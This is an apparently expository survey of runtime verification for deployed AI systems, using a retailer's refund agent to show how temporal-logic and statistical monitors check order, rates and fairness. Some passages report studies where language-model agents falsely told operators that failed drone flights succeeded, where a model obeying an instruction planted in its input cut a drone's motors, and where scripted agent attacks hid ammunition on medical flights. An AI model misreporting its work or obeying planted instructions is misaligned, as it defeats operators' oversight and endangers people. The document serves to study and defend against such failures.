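# Runtime verification for AI systems in organisations: formal and statistical methods for checking deployed models

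## Runtime verification and its move from autonomous machines to organisations

Runtime verification is a method for checking a computer system while it is running. A separate program monitors what the system does, compares it with a precisely written requirement and raises an alarm when the system violates that requirement. The field took its name from a workshop in 2001. Early work by Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roșu at NASA's Ames Research Center produced a tool that checked Java programs for errors by analysing one run at a time, and engineers later used the method on spacecraft, aircraft and drones. Researchers now propose it for the AI systems that companies, hospitals and public agencies run every day, such as a bank's fraud filter or a retailer's customer-service agent that answers messages and pays refunds.

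### Traces, specifications and verdicts

The checking program, called the *monitor*, reads a *trace*, which is a time-ordered record of events or measurements. The trace of a drone flight is a stream of positions and speeds. The trace of the customer-service agent is a log showing that a customer asked for a refund, the agent looked up the order, a supervisor approved the refund and the agent paid it. A *specification* is a requirement precise enough for a program to check a trace against it. "Treat refunds with care" is too vague, but "Approval must come before payment" is precise enough once someone has decided which log entries count as an approval and which as a payment.

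The monitor returns a *verdict* of satisfied, violated or undecided. It needs the undecided verdict because it observes only the beginning of a run that may go on indefinitely. Bollig (2026) gives a small example in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes. All of a system's events are routine except one, which is either an error or a harmless signal. The specification is that no error ever occurs. The verdict stays undecided while only routine events have occurred. An error changes it to violated. The harmless signal changes it to satisfied, because the monitor has a model of the system that rules out any later error. Without the model, the monitor could never return "satisfied", because the next event could always be an error. Bollig calls a system without a reliable model a black box, and a large language model is one for nearly every organisation that uses it.

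Testing and proof are mostly done before deployment. A tester chooses inputs and looks at the results. Model checking, a form of automated proof, searches all the behaviours that a mathematical model of the system allows. If one of them breaks the property being checked, the search returns it as a counterexample. A monitor works with whatever inputs come from users and surroundings, since constructing test sequences is outside its job, as *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) points out. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report from a European research network, calls the method lightweight yet rigorous because it analyses a single execution. Because a monitor observes only part of what the system could do, *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) ranks its guarantees below those of model checking. However, a monitor checks the real system in real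 use, while a model checker's guarantee depends on how accurately its model represents the system.

A monitor can raise a *false alarm*, which is an alarm when the specification holds, or it can miss a violation. *Detection delay* is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of a violation and the alarm. Some of this delay does not depend on the monitor. Bollig describes toy systems in which an error happens out of the observer's sight. In one, a visible symptom follows two steps later. In another, the symptom always appears, but the wait has no upper limit. In a third, a run with the error produces the same trace as a run without it, so no monitor can detect the error.

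Many requirements for AI systems concern a rate, which needs some statistics. The *risk* of a model is its expected loss,

$$R = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

where $X$ is the input, $f(X)$ the model's decision, $Y$ the true outcome and $\ell$ the cost of deciding $f(X)$ when the truth is $Y$. If a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the risk is simply the probability of a wrong decision. Safety engineers use the word in much the same way: Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, take risk as the severity of a harm times its frequency.

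The expectation in that formula is taken over the cases the model meets, so the risk can rise even if the model does not change. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data in use and the data on which a team built or tested the model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) separates changes in the inputs, in how often each outcome occurs, and in the relation between input and outcome. For example, a retailer that starts selling furniture will see new kinds of question. If it shortens its return period, some of the old answers will become wrong even though the questions stay the same, so checking the inputs will not reveal the change. Some shifts do no harm, and a monitor that treats every shift as damage will produce false alarms.

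### Why machines with learned parts need checking in use

Suppose a delivery drone must stay out of a no-fly zone. Its best estimate of its position is just outside the boundary, so a monitor that reads only this estimate returns "satisfied". Tiger and Heintz (2020), in *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, show the same situation with the measurement error included. For the same best estimate, the probability that the drone is inside the zone is 10% with some uncertainty about its position and 40% with more.

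So the specification has to include a tolerated probability, and somebody has to choose it. A limit of 5% would trigger an alarm in both cases, while a limit of 20% would trigger one only in the worse case. Lowering the limit means fewer missed violations but more false alarms, and every false alarm makes the drone take a detour or interrupt a delivery. Tiger and Heintz built a formal language, ProbSTL, in which engineers can write such limits.

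Tiger and Heintz argue that proving before take-off that the drone will stay out would require unrealistic assumptions about surroundings that are uncertain and change quickly. Learned components make proof harder. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a survey of drone computing, notes that formal proof is difficult to scale to AI models with millions of parameters.

Testing alone takes too long to show that a system meets very strict safety requirements. If a system has run for $n$ hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another $n$ hours without failure at roughly fifty-fifty. Commercial aircraft must keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion hours, so tests alone would need about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than a century. Aircraft engineers can rely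 on less testing because they examine the design closely enough to be confident that it contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible at present for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. The remaining option is to check that the safety properties hold in the circumstances the system meets in operation.

This means trusting the monitor instead of the learned component, which is an improvement only if the monitor is simpler and gets its information about the world independently. A virtual fence around a drone meets both conditions, because ordinary navigation equipment supplies the position and conventional software compares it with the boundary. Engineers can also prove properties of such a monitor. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that flew on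 drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team proved that the monitors' generated C code was correct.

A self-driving car is harder to monitor because the monitor needs pedestrians' locations, which usually come from learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby recount the fatal Uber accident in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds, the car's sensors classified the victim as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as unknown, and the system never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that relied on this data would have applied its safety rule to incorrect information, even if the rule itself was sound.

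Language models have since flown drones too, at least in the laboratory. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, let a range of models fly simulated and real aircraft through a server that checked every command. In 110 trials where the model was invited to cross a virtual fence, the models declined 48 times, the server blocked the other 62 attempts, and no aircraft left its zone. A weaker safeguard, which required the model to return a one-time code before the server would cut the motors, failed when a model following a malicious instruction planted in its input returned the code and cut them.

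The same experiments show why a trace should not rely on a model's account of its own actions. Of 124 failed flights, the models reported 62 to the operator as successes. In 23 of these, the server had sent the model a true but misleading message, most often the word "success" for a movement command that the autopilot had accepted but not yet carried out. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore scored flights from telemetry and ignored the model's account. A retailer faces the same choice between logging an agent's message that it has sent a refund and logging the payment itself. The flights took place mostly in simulation, and Ramos Silva and Burke rightly present the clean safety score over 110 trials as an observation under test conditions.

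### The proposal for organisations

Mattias Tiger, the first author of the drone paper, also co-wrote *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a framework for running AI applications from first idea to daily use. The paper presents the framework's monitoring as an extension of runtime verification from safety-critical AI to organisational operations. It came from a Swedish project on data-driven organisations, whose consortium included companies such as Volvo Group, IBM and Red Hat, public bodies such as the Swedish Tax Agency, Statistics Sweden and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, and research institutes, including Linköping University.

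The researchers held a series of workshops with organisations at different stages of AI adoption. In each workshop, the organisation described its current process, using past and ongoing projects as examples, and then discussed the difficulties it faced or expected. The researchers revised their description to include the best practices they heard about, discussed the result, and presented it to a larger number of new organisations, then incorporated their comments. This is a sensible way to learn what practitioners do and where they have difficulty, but it cannot show that the framework works. The paper does not report the number of workshops or participants, and it does not measure any organisation before and after adoption.

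The framework divides the life of an AI application into four processes:

- The data process turns raw records into clean, versioned data sets.
- The model process trains models on them and prepares one for use, for instance by running it in parallel with the current system while its outputs affect nobody.
- The inference process serves the model, which means validating requests, sending each to the right model version and returning answers on time.
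- The application process builds those answers into software and working routines and follows what people do with them.

Established practice for operating machine-learning models (MLOps) mostly stops once a model is live and under technical monitoring. Jönsson and colleagues extend it to the application and its use, because that is where value, or the lack of it, shows up.

The division matters for monitoring because a bad outcome can come from any of the four processes. The same wrong refund could result from an out-of-date product list, a new model version that is too generous, a timeout that cuts off the order history, or a supervisor who approves every request without reading it. Jönsson and colleagues therefore want monitors on all four processes, and logs that record which model version and data version produced each prediction, so that staff can trace a deviation to its source.

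On method, Jönsson and colleagues argue chiefly that statistical and formal monitoring belong together. Statistical monitors track quantities such as data drift or calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Formal monitors check logical properties of a trace. The researchers argue that measurements alone cannot guarantee safety, legality or compliance with policy. The refund example supports this, since an agent with an excellent average can still make a payment that nobody approved while barely changing the average.

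A requirement that at most 2% of answers may be wrong cannot be checked from any single conversation, because one wrong answer does not violate it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, makes the same division. It judges proof of a whole system impractical at present when the system contains a large language model, and recommends runtime verification as a complement. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, can express that an alarm must follow drift within a fixed number of steps. In its basic form it cannot directly express a limit on the rate of false positives over a moving window, because it cannot add up numbers.

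There are therefore good logical reasons to combine the two, but less practical evidence for doing so. The monitoring chapter of *AI Application Operations* describes formal monitoring but reports no deployment of it, and gives no specification from a consortium member, count of alarms or estimate of cost. Its sample property is that the probability of violating some constraint within five seconds must stay below 1%, which is a time scale suited to robots. Much of the research it cites for formal monitoring also concerns cyber-physical and autonomous systems. The chapter presents ProbSTL, the language from the drone paper, as the most mature form of monitoring that an organisation can reach.

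### What changes between a drone and a refund desk

A drone's monitor can use the laws of mechanics to predict the drone's motion. Tiger and Heintz combine each position measurement with a simple model of motion to estimate probabilities for where the drone is now and where it will be a second later. There are no such laws for customer complaints. A retailer can extrapolate from last year's messages, but a faulty product or a viral post can change the mix overnight. Any probability in an organisation's specification therefore has to come from past data and the assumption that the future will resemble it.

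Business records have one advantage over sensors, in that no measurement noise obscures whether a payment is in the ledger. That advantage disappears when a requirement depends on the meaning of text. To check whether the agent promised a refund, for example, the monitor will probably need another fallible model.

The settings differ even more in how long outcomes take to arrive. In one of Tiger and Heintz's simulations, a new altitude reading arrives ten times a second, so the monitor can soon check whether the drone was where it should have been. Solozobov compiles the corresponding delays for risk decisions: days or weeks before a cardholder reports a fraudulent charge, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions. An alarm that relies on true outcomes cannot sound before they arrive. If a model makes 1,000 decisions a day and outcomes take 60 days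 to arrive, it will make 60,000 decisions after it breaks before there is any evidence of the failure from outcomes.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows the effect for a classifier in mental health, where the outcome is whether a patient eventually seeks treatment. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A detector fired soon after the decline began when outcomes were available immediately, but it never fired during the simulation when they arrived a month late. This is partly because a month was 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, but late outcomes also delay detection in real deployments. Sometimes usable outcome data never arrives. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that in clinical settings the system's own recommendation may alter the outcome. If a patient stays well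 after treatment, it is unclear whether the warning was right, and ethical or regulatory limits can prevent leaving a comparison group untreated.

Responsibility is also more scattered in organisations. Every command to Ramos Silva and Burke's drones passed through one server, which could inspect and block it. The framework of Jönsson and colleagues lists nine roles, from data engineer to legal counsel, and covers only a single organisation. The model often comes from one supplier, the hosting from another and the application from a third. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They found that developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information that monitoring needs. Some employees also use AI tools through personal accounts, which leave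 the employer no record. A drone's designers can start from a boundary on a map, but workshop participants doubted that organisations know what to look for. One of them remarked, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

A system also needs a response once the monitor raises an alarm. A drone can land, and a failing train can stop. Ramos Silva and Burke designed their server so that, when telemetry goes stale, it refuses commands that start motion but still accepts those that recover the aircraft. Aviation practice goes further and hands control to a simpler fallback controller. Even for machines, choosing a response is not always easy. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that emergency braking alone is adequate for a self-driving car, whose hazards go well beyond forward collisions.

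A refund desk has no obvious equivalent of landing. If the retailer switches the agent off, messages pile up; if it freezes all payments, it withholds money it owes. Jönsson and colleagues suggest substitutes that keep the service running, such as a safer model or answers drawn only from retrieved documents, with written instructions on who assesses the problem and when to return to an earlier version. They generally favour detecting problems automatically and having a person decide how to respond. This keeps someone accountable, but every false alarm then takes up staff time, and Solozobov warns that repeated false alarms reduce the trust of the people who are supposed to act on them.

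## Turning an organisation's rules into specifications a monitor can check

A monitor can check only what someone has written down precisely, so an organisation has to begin with its own rules. Take the retailer's customer-service agent. It can look up a customer, open an order, pay a refund and escalate a case to staff. The retailer has five requirements for the agent and the desk around it:

- **R1.** The agent checks the customer's identity before it opens order data, and each refund has an approval for that order from the past 24 hours.
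- **R2.** When the queue of open cases rises above 200, it returns to 200 or fewer within 30 minutes.
- **R3.** The rate of wrong refund decisions stays within 2 percentage points of the 3% that the retailer measured when it accepted the agent.
- **R4.** The approval rates of two customer groups differ by at most 5 percentage points.
- **R5.** Staff resolve an escalated case on the same day with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85.

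Most organisations already have rules to work from. *SoK* points out that four of the five commitments in the fact-checking profession's code of principles regulate how checkers work rather than what they conclude, and that such a code already has the structure of a specification. A refund policy has a similar structure. Numerical limits more often come from project planning. Jönsson and colleagues advise teams to write down, before they build anything, the outcomes they hope for, the early measurements that would indicate them, and the safety, legal and ethical guardrails that must hold. The application must then reach a threshold at each stage of the project before the next stage begins. They treat these thresholds as provisional, because only real use shows whether the application is worth having.

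### Choosing a formalism for each requirement

R1 is about the order of events, which is what temporal logic describes. Write $\mathbf{G}$ for "at every point of the trace" and $\mathbf{O}$ for "now or at some earlier point". A first attempt at the approval half is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{refund} \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{approval}).$$

This is far too weak. Its building blocks are Boolean facts, true or false at each point, with no place for an order number or a clock time. A single approval on launch day would license every refund from then on. The retailer needs a version with data and time in it:

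$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall o\,\big(\text{refund}(o) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}_{\le 24\,\text{h}}\,\text{approval}(o)\big),$$

where $o$ ranges over order numbers. Logicians call this language metric first-order temporal logic: "metric" for the time window and "first-order" for the phrase "for every order". Even this formula lets two refunds on the same order rest on one approval. If the retailer wants a fresh approval for each payment, the approvals must carry a refund number as well.

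Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, formalised the identity half of R1 for a simulated retailer. Under the English policy, the agent must confirm who the user is before proceeding with any task. The formal rule requires an identity look-up before any call that opens an order. It also requires that the look-up found a user, that the order exists and that this user owns it. The English policy does not mention ownership, but without that condition a customer could identify herself correctly and then read a stranger's order. The trace does not record ownership either, so their system, Agent-C, queries the order database whenever the agent proposes a call that opens an order.

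R2 concerns a number that changes over time. Signal temporal logic keeps the temporal operators but uses comparisons on a measured signal as its basic facts. With $q$ for the length of the queue and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}$ for "at some point in the next 30 minutes", R2 becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(q > 200 \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\; q \le 200\big).$$

Writing the rule as a formula exposes a loophole. The queue breaks the rule only if it stays above 200 for 30 consecutive minutes, so a queue of 400 that dips to 200 for one minute in every 25 complies. A manager who finds that unacceptable needs a different rule, perhaps a cap on the total minutes per day above 200.

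R3 needs arithmetic that Boolean past-time logic lacks. A formula in that logic corresponds to a monitor with a fixed number of internal states, but to compute a weekly error rate the monitor has to keep two counts with no upper limit, because a week may bring 500 refund decisions or 50,000. For a window of exactly 100 decisions, an engineer could in principle list every forbidden pattern, but there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six wrong decisions out of 100.

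R3 limits the agent's risk $R$, its true error rate, which a monitor has to infer from a sample. Even a perfect count of the errors in a window does not show whether the agent meets R3. If the true error rate is still 3% and errors are independent, about 8% of all windows of 100 decisions will contain six or more errors, and a monitor that raised an alarm at each of them would mostly be detecting chance variation. Read literally, R3 also forbids an error rate below 1%. The retailer presumably has no objection to a rate that low, so the specification keeps only the upper limit, $R \le 0.05$. The 3% is also an estimate. If the acceptance test covered 1,000 decisions, the estimate's standard error is about half a percentage point, and someone has to decide whether the 5% limit is fixed or should allow for that uncertainty.

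R4 compares two conditional probabilities. With $A=1$ for an approved refund and $G$ for the customer's group, it reads

$$\big|\,P(A=1 \mid G=a) - P(A=1 \mid G=b)\,\big| \le 0.05.$$

A single refusal cannot violate this rule, however unfair it is to the customer. R5 is also about a probability, but it concerns the behaviour of staff. Planners use such probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which each open case has a given probability of moving to "resolved" or remaining open overnight. The model's backlog forecast can be trusted only while the real probability lies in the assumed interval. The upper limit is also useful, because a sudden jump to 95% might mean that staff have begun closing cases unread.

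Sometimes one rule needs several formalisms. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated agents for defence staff. One clause forbids an aircraft under the protective medical marking to carry anything outside its medical function. In the paper's scenario, the agent obtains the marking, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest and orders the crossing. Each call is admissible on its own. The manifest's cargo field still reads "cargo", and only the free-text note mentions ammunition.

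Kekatos and colleagues split each clause into a triple $\langle \varphi_S, \varphi_T, \varphi_\Sigma \rangle$. The spatial part $\varphi_S$ covers where an action may take effect and where a record may travel, the temporal part $\varphi_T$ covers order and deadlines, and the semantic part $\varphi_\Sigma$ covers what a text means. Each part has its own monitor, all three monitors read the same stream of events, and a fourth component combines their verdicts. One reason for a separate spatial monitor is mathematical. Whether a casualty record can reach a partner's server depends on chains of open channels of any length, and no single first-order formula can express this for networks of every size. As Kekatos and colleagues concede, an engineer can write out all the paths in a known network with a fixed number of computers, so the split is sometimes a matter of convenience.

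In each of two military domains, all nine scripted attacks succeeded without the monitors. None succeeded when all three parts were active and the system also blocked suspected violations, and none of the nine harmless runs was refused. With only one or two parts active, a substantial share of the attacks succeeded. The same team wrote the attacks and the rules, so the result supports combining the parts but doesn't show how often real agents would evade them. A third test domain, an agent handling personal data under European privacy law, is closer to the retailer's case. There the spatial part only checked a label giving each record's location.

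### What a finite trace can settle

For some specifications, the verdict stays undecided however long the monitor runs. Bollig sorts specifications by what a finite beginning of a run can establish. If a run violates a *safety* property, it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. R1 is a safety property because nothing that happens later can supply the approval that an earlier refund lacked. If a run satisfies a *co-safety* property, such as "the agent hands this case to a person at some point", it reaches a point after which no continuation can violate the property. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains that a safety monitor can return only "violated" or "undecided", and a co-safety monitor only "satisfied" or "undecided". The retailer will therefore never see "satisfied" for R1 as a whole while the agent remains in service.

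A monitor's final verdict is also permanent, so after one unapproved refund, a monitor for the whole of R1 would give no verdicts on later refunds. Dropping the outer $\mathbf{G}$ and evaluating the inner condition at every refund gives a separate verdict for each one.

A monitor cannot check some reasonable-sounding rules. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives the standard example, "this event occurs infinitely often", which no finite trace can confirm or refute. The business equivalent is "every complaint eventually receives an answer". An unanswered complaint may still be answered later, and a perfect record may be followed by a complaint that is never answered. Bollig calls a property *monitorable* if every finite beginning has some continuation that leads to a final verdict. The complaint rule is not monitorable because no beginning has such a continuation.

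Adding a deadline solves this problem. "Every complaint receives an answer within two days" is a safety property, and so is R2, whose violation is certain once the 30 minutes have passed. Another solution is to declare that the trace ends. Agent-C adds a closing event to each conversation, so that any obligation still open at that point counts as unmet. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues for keeping the infinite run as the reference instead of redefining temporal properties for finite traces, and for giving a verdict only when a finite beginning of the run is enough to determine it. Both positions make sense for the retailer, because each conversation ends but the service as a whole has no planned end.

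Kekatos and colleagues use only clauses about the past or the current state, so every clause has a definite verdict at every moment. This restriction can weaken a rule. They formalise the rule that urgent casualties must be evacuated within the hour as a requirement that, when a flight launches, the report of the casualty is at most one hour old. If the flight never launches, this version is not broken. They acknowledge that their framework cannot express an obligation such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility". A retailer that rewrote a promise of prompt refunds in this way would likewise get no alarm about the refunds it never paid.

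No finite trace can prove that R3, R4 or R5 is met or violated, because any finite record is compatible with any rate strictly between 0 and 1. For example, an agent with a true error rate of 3% could make 200 wrong decisions in a row, though this is extremely unlikely. Monitors for these requirements therefore have to return verdicts with a stated probability of error.

### From policy text to formula

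Much of the difficulty comes from ambiguity in the English rules. "The same day" in R5 could mean the calendar day, the working day or 24 hours, which matters for a case escalated at ten to midnight. A "wrong refund decision" in R3 may or may not include refusing a refund that was due. The 24 hours in R1 could run back from the customer's request or from the payment. Only the retailer can answer these questions, so a translator that chooses an answer without telling the retailer is setting company policy.

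Language models can now translate rules into formal specifications. Researchers usually test whether a translation is logically equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both. The two can be written differently, as with "always not $p$" and "not ever $p$". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and reports a wide gap between well-formed and correct output. Leading models produce valid temporal-logic syntax more than 90% of the time. On a benchmark for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, GPT-4o wrote valid files in 96.1% of cases but correct ones in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model wrote correct files in 34.2% of cases.

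Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, found much the same for temporal logic. They trained a translator on more than 200,000 requirements from thirteen domains, and 28% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference. An automatic check confirmed that 86% were neither contradictory nor trivially true, so at least two in three of the formulas that passed did not match the reference. For example, a formula that wrongly required a refund *before* each approval would pass the check.

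These scores may understate what current models can do, since GPT-4o and Flan-T5, the model under Quansah and Bonnah's translator, are well behind them. Scoring can also be harsh on ambiguous text. *LTLGuard* (2026) notes that one widely used set of hard examples accepts only the meaning an expert had in mind, even when other readings are plausible. Results for the kind of rule a retailer writes look better. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language, then ran a small agent under the generated rules and under hand-written ones. With either set, the agent followed the policy in every task and completed 42.11% of the tasks. That is encouraging, but the generated rules contained extra checks, and the comparison used only cooperative customers, so the two sets could still differ on a conversation that a fraudster constructs.

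Another approach limits what the translator can write. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces text generation with a fixed set of questions about each instruction, such as whether it names a place that the robot must never enter. The answers select ready-made patterns and fill in their blanks. For nested rules, another version builds the formula from the top down, choosing one symbol for each open position. Every output is syntactically valid by construction. On a new benchmark for a mine rover, the method made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model tested. It can still choose the wrong pattern, and the question-based version cannot express a rule that its patterns do not cover.

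Schön and colleagues designed their translator to work without asking the user questions, because a robot has to act at once. A retailer changes its refund policy only a few times a year, so its translator has time to ask. Dantas and colleagues describe translators that ask the user when a requirement is ambiguous, which reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

Someone still has to approve the formula, and it is not obvious who can, because neither the refund manager nor the engineer knows both the policy and the logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study of misconceptions about temporal logic, warns that nothing safeguards against a misunderstood property, because the checking tool will apply it exactly as written. *STL* (2023), which tested how well people can validate a system's behaviour from such specifications, concluded that the formulas are not inherently readable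 and that experts overestimate how readable they are. An engineer's approval of a formula is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

Quansah and Bonnah's system translates formulas back into plain language so that domain experts can review them, and human raters judged its explanations accurate. However, a model writes these explanations, and a fluent one can hide an error in the formula. It also helps to show experts concrete cases, such as giving the refund manager a short log with an approval on Monday at 09:00 and a refund on Tuesday at 09:30, and ask whether they are acceptable. If her answer differs from the monitor's verdict on the same log, either the formula misstates the policy or she has misread it.

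### When the facts are in free text

The formula for R1 treats "approval" as a fact in the log, which it is if supervisors approve refunds by clicking a button. If they instead write something like "fine by me, but check the receipt", a program has to decide whether this is an approval, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Even when the formula is correct, the classifier's errors can cause more false alarms than there are real violations. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds a day, ten of them without approval, and a classifier is used to find approvals in supervisors' messages. If it misses 2% of the real approvals, it causes about 20 false alarms a day. If it also wrongly detects an approval for one of the ten unapproved refunds, only nine of the monitor's 29 or so daily alarms are real violations.

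Kekatos and colleagues include this doubt in the verdict by having their monitors return one of four values: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. A verdict is definite when it is based on an explicit marking on a record, and presumptive when it is based on a guess from the record's text. When several monitors check the same action, the worst verdict in that order applies. The operator chooses whether a presumed violation blocks the action or goes to a person for review. The presumptive verdicts don't include a numerical measure of uncertainty. In the experiments, the text monitor was a fixed list of suspicious words, and Kekatos and colleagues state that it has no measured error rate. They suggest replacing it with a calibrated classifier that abstains when its confidence is low.

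A label from elsewhere in the software is no more reliable than the process that produced it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) tested AgenticRV, a framework for connecting different kinds of monitor to AI agents, on seven scripted runs of an incident-response workflow. In one run, the application labelled a report as free of secrets although its text contained a marker for an access key. A temporal monitor that received only the label let the report out. Another monitor, which searched the raw text, stopped the report but could not check approvals. Of six unsafe requests, each monitor alone missed two, and the two together missed none.

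Where possible, it is better to turn the judgement into a recorded act. Ferrando does not accept a model's statement that an action is approved as evidence of approval, and uses separate application code to validate it. Kamath and colleagues added a tool to their simulated shop that does nothing except record the customer's consent in the trace. The monitor can check for this record directly, but since the agent calls the tool, the record is only as reliable as the agent's reading of the conversation. For R1, the approval should come from the supervisor's own login. R3 cannot be handled this way, because deciding whether a refund was wrong takes judgement, and an AI judge's errors affect the estimated rate.

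### What the monitor gets to see

The facts also have to reach the monitor. An agent's activity is spread over several systems, such as one that runs the workflow, one that holds the orders and one that makes payments. AgenticRV uses code called an *adapter* at each system to turn local activity into events with a common format. Each event has an identifier, source, kind, timestamp and data. The framework has adapters for LangGraph, a library for building agent workflows, and for two protocols through which agents reach tools and other agents.

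Each monitor then receives its own reduced view. *Projection* selects the fields that the monitor may receive, and *abstraction* converts them into the monitor's input. For R1, projection might keep the event's kind, time and order number and drop the customer's message. Abstraction would turn a completed call to the approval system into the fact $\text{approval}(o)$. Either step can discard an entire event. Reducing the view can keep private correspondence out of a monitor that only checks approvals, but it can also remove information on which the verdict depends.

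Ferrando states exactly when it does. Let $H$ be the set of traces that can occur in the deployment, $\mathrm{obs}(\tau)$ what the monitor receives from trace $\tau$, and $b(\tau)$ the right answer for that trace. The view is *sufficient* if

$$\forall \tau, \tau' \in H:\quad \mathrm{obs}(\tau) = \mathrm{obs}(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; b(\tau) = b(\tau').$$

A monitor can be exact only if all traces that produce the same observation require the same answer. When this condition holds, an exact monitor exists in principle, because it can return that shared answer for each observation. If two traces produce the same observation but require different answers, any monitor limited to those observations will be wrong about at least one of them.

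Suppose the retailer's approval system logs approvals without an order number, and the abstraction reduces refunds to match:

| What happened | What the monitor receives | Correct answer for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for order A, then refund for order A | approval, refund | satisfied for this refund |
| Approval for order A, then refund for order B | approval, refund | violated |

Improving the formula or the algorithm can't help. The monitor can either accept both refunds and miss the violation, or reject both and hold up a legitimate payment. Ferrando produced both kinds of failure in a test with eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe. With events from both the workflow and the tool server, grouped by incident, the monitors made no mistakes. When he erased the incident number, the monitor allowed a report about one incident because another had been approved. When he kept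 the numbers but removed the workflow's events, the monitor no longer received the approvals and blocked both legitimate reports.

The set $H$ matters as much as the view. If every conversation concerns exactly one order and has its own monitor, the case in the second row of the table cannot occur, so the missing order number causes no problem. If the retailer later lets customers discuss two orders in one conversation, the missing number becomes a problem even though the monitor is unchanged.

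A specification can just as easily misrepresent a rule's time limit. One of Ferrando's rules requires an approval within the last six steps of the trace, where a step is whatever the monitor receives. Filtering out some routine events to save computing time leaves fewer steps between an old approval and the current step, so the approval may count as recent. Kekatos and colleagues warn of the opposite error. One tool call can make several facts true at once, and a monitor that counts each fact as a separate step reaches the end of its window too soon. R1's limit is in hours, so its monitor needs timestamps rather than a count of events. Even with timestamps, AgenticRV orders events by delivery, so a properly approved refund will look unapproved if the supervisor's approval reaches the monitor late.

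The same test applies to the retailer's other requirements. If software samples the queue every ten minutes, it misses a brief dip to 200 between samples, so two afternoons can have identical samples even though only one satisfies R2. A monitor cannot reach any verdict on R4 if the log omits the customer's group. For R5, the log must show when staff resolved the case, which may differ from when the software closed it.

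Most of this work remains manual. AgenticRV does not derive rules from policy documents. For the incident-response example, the developer selected 17 fields for the temporal monitor, excluded four and wrote 57 lines of code for the abstraction. The framework checks that such a configuration is complete and that its functions can run, but not that it is sufficient. A reviewer has to check sufficiency by looking for a pair of traces like the two refunds above, and repeat the check whenever someone changes a filter, a log format or the workflow.

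## Checking the order of actions with temporal logic

R1, the retailer's rule on identity checks and approvals, is about the order of events. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic because software can turn a formula into a monitor automatically. The best-known version is *linear temporal logic*, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. "Linear" means a formula describes one sequence of events, like a log, rather than a tree of possible futures.

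### The operators

Formulas combine facts about single positions of the trace, such as "a refund happens here", using "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and operators that refer to other positions. The formula $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ ("next") holds at a position if $\varphi$ holds at the one after it. The formula $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") holds at position $i$ if $\psi$ holds at some position $j \ge i$ and $\varphi$ holds at every position from $i$ up to, but not including, $j$. The formula $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") is short for $\text{true}\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi$, and $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ ("always") is short for $\neg\mathbf{F}\,\neg\varphi$.

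The past-time operators mirror them. $\varphi\,\mathbf{S}\,\psi$ ("since") holds at position $i$ if $\psi$ held at some position $j \le i$ and $\varphi$ has held at every later position up to and including $i$. "Once", $\mathbf{O}\,\varphi$, is short for $\text{true}\,\mathbf{S}\,\varphi$. "Since" is useful for the identity half of R1:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{open} \rightarrow (\neg\text{logout}\;\mathbf{S}\;\text{identified})\big).$$

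Whenever the agent opens an order, the customer must have identified herself and not logged out since. The formula $\mathbf{O}\,\text{identified}$ requires only that an identification happened at some point, so one identity check in the morning would cover whoever used the same chat window in the afternoon.

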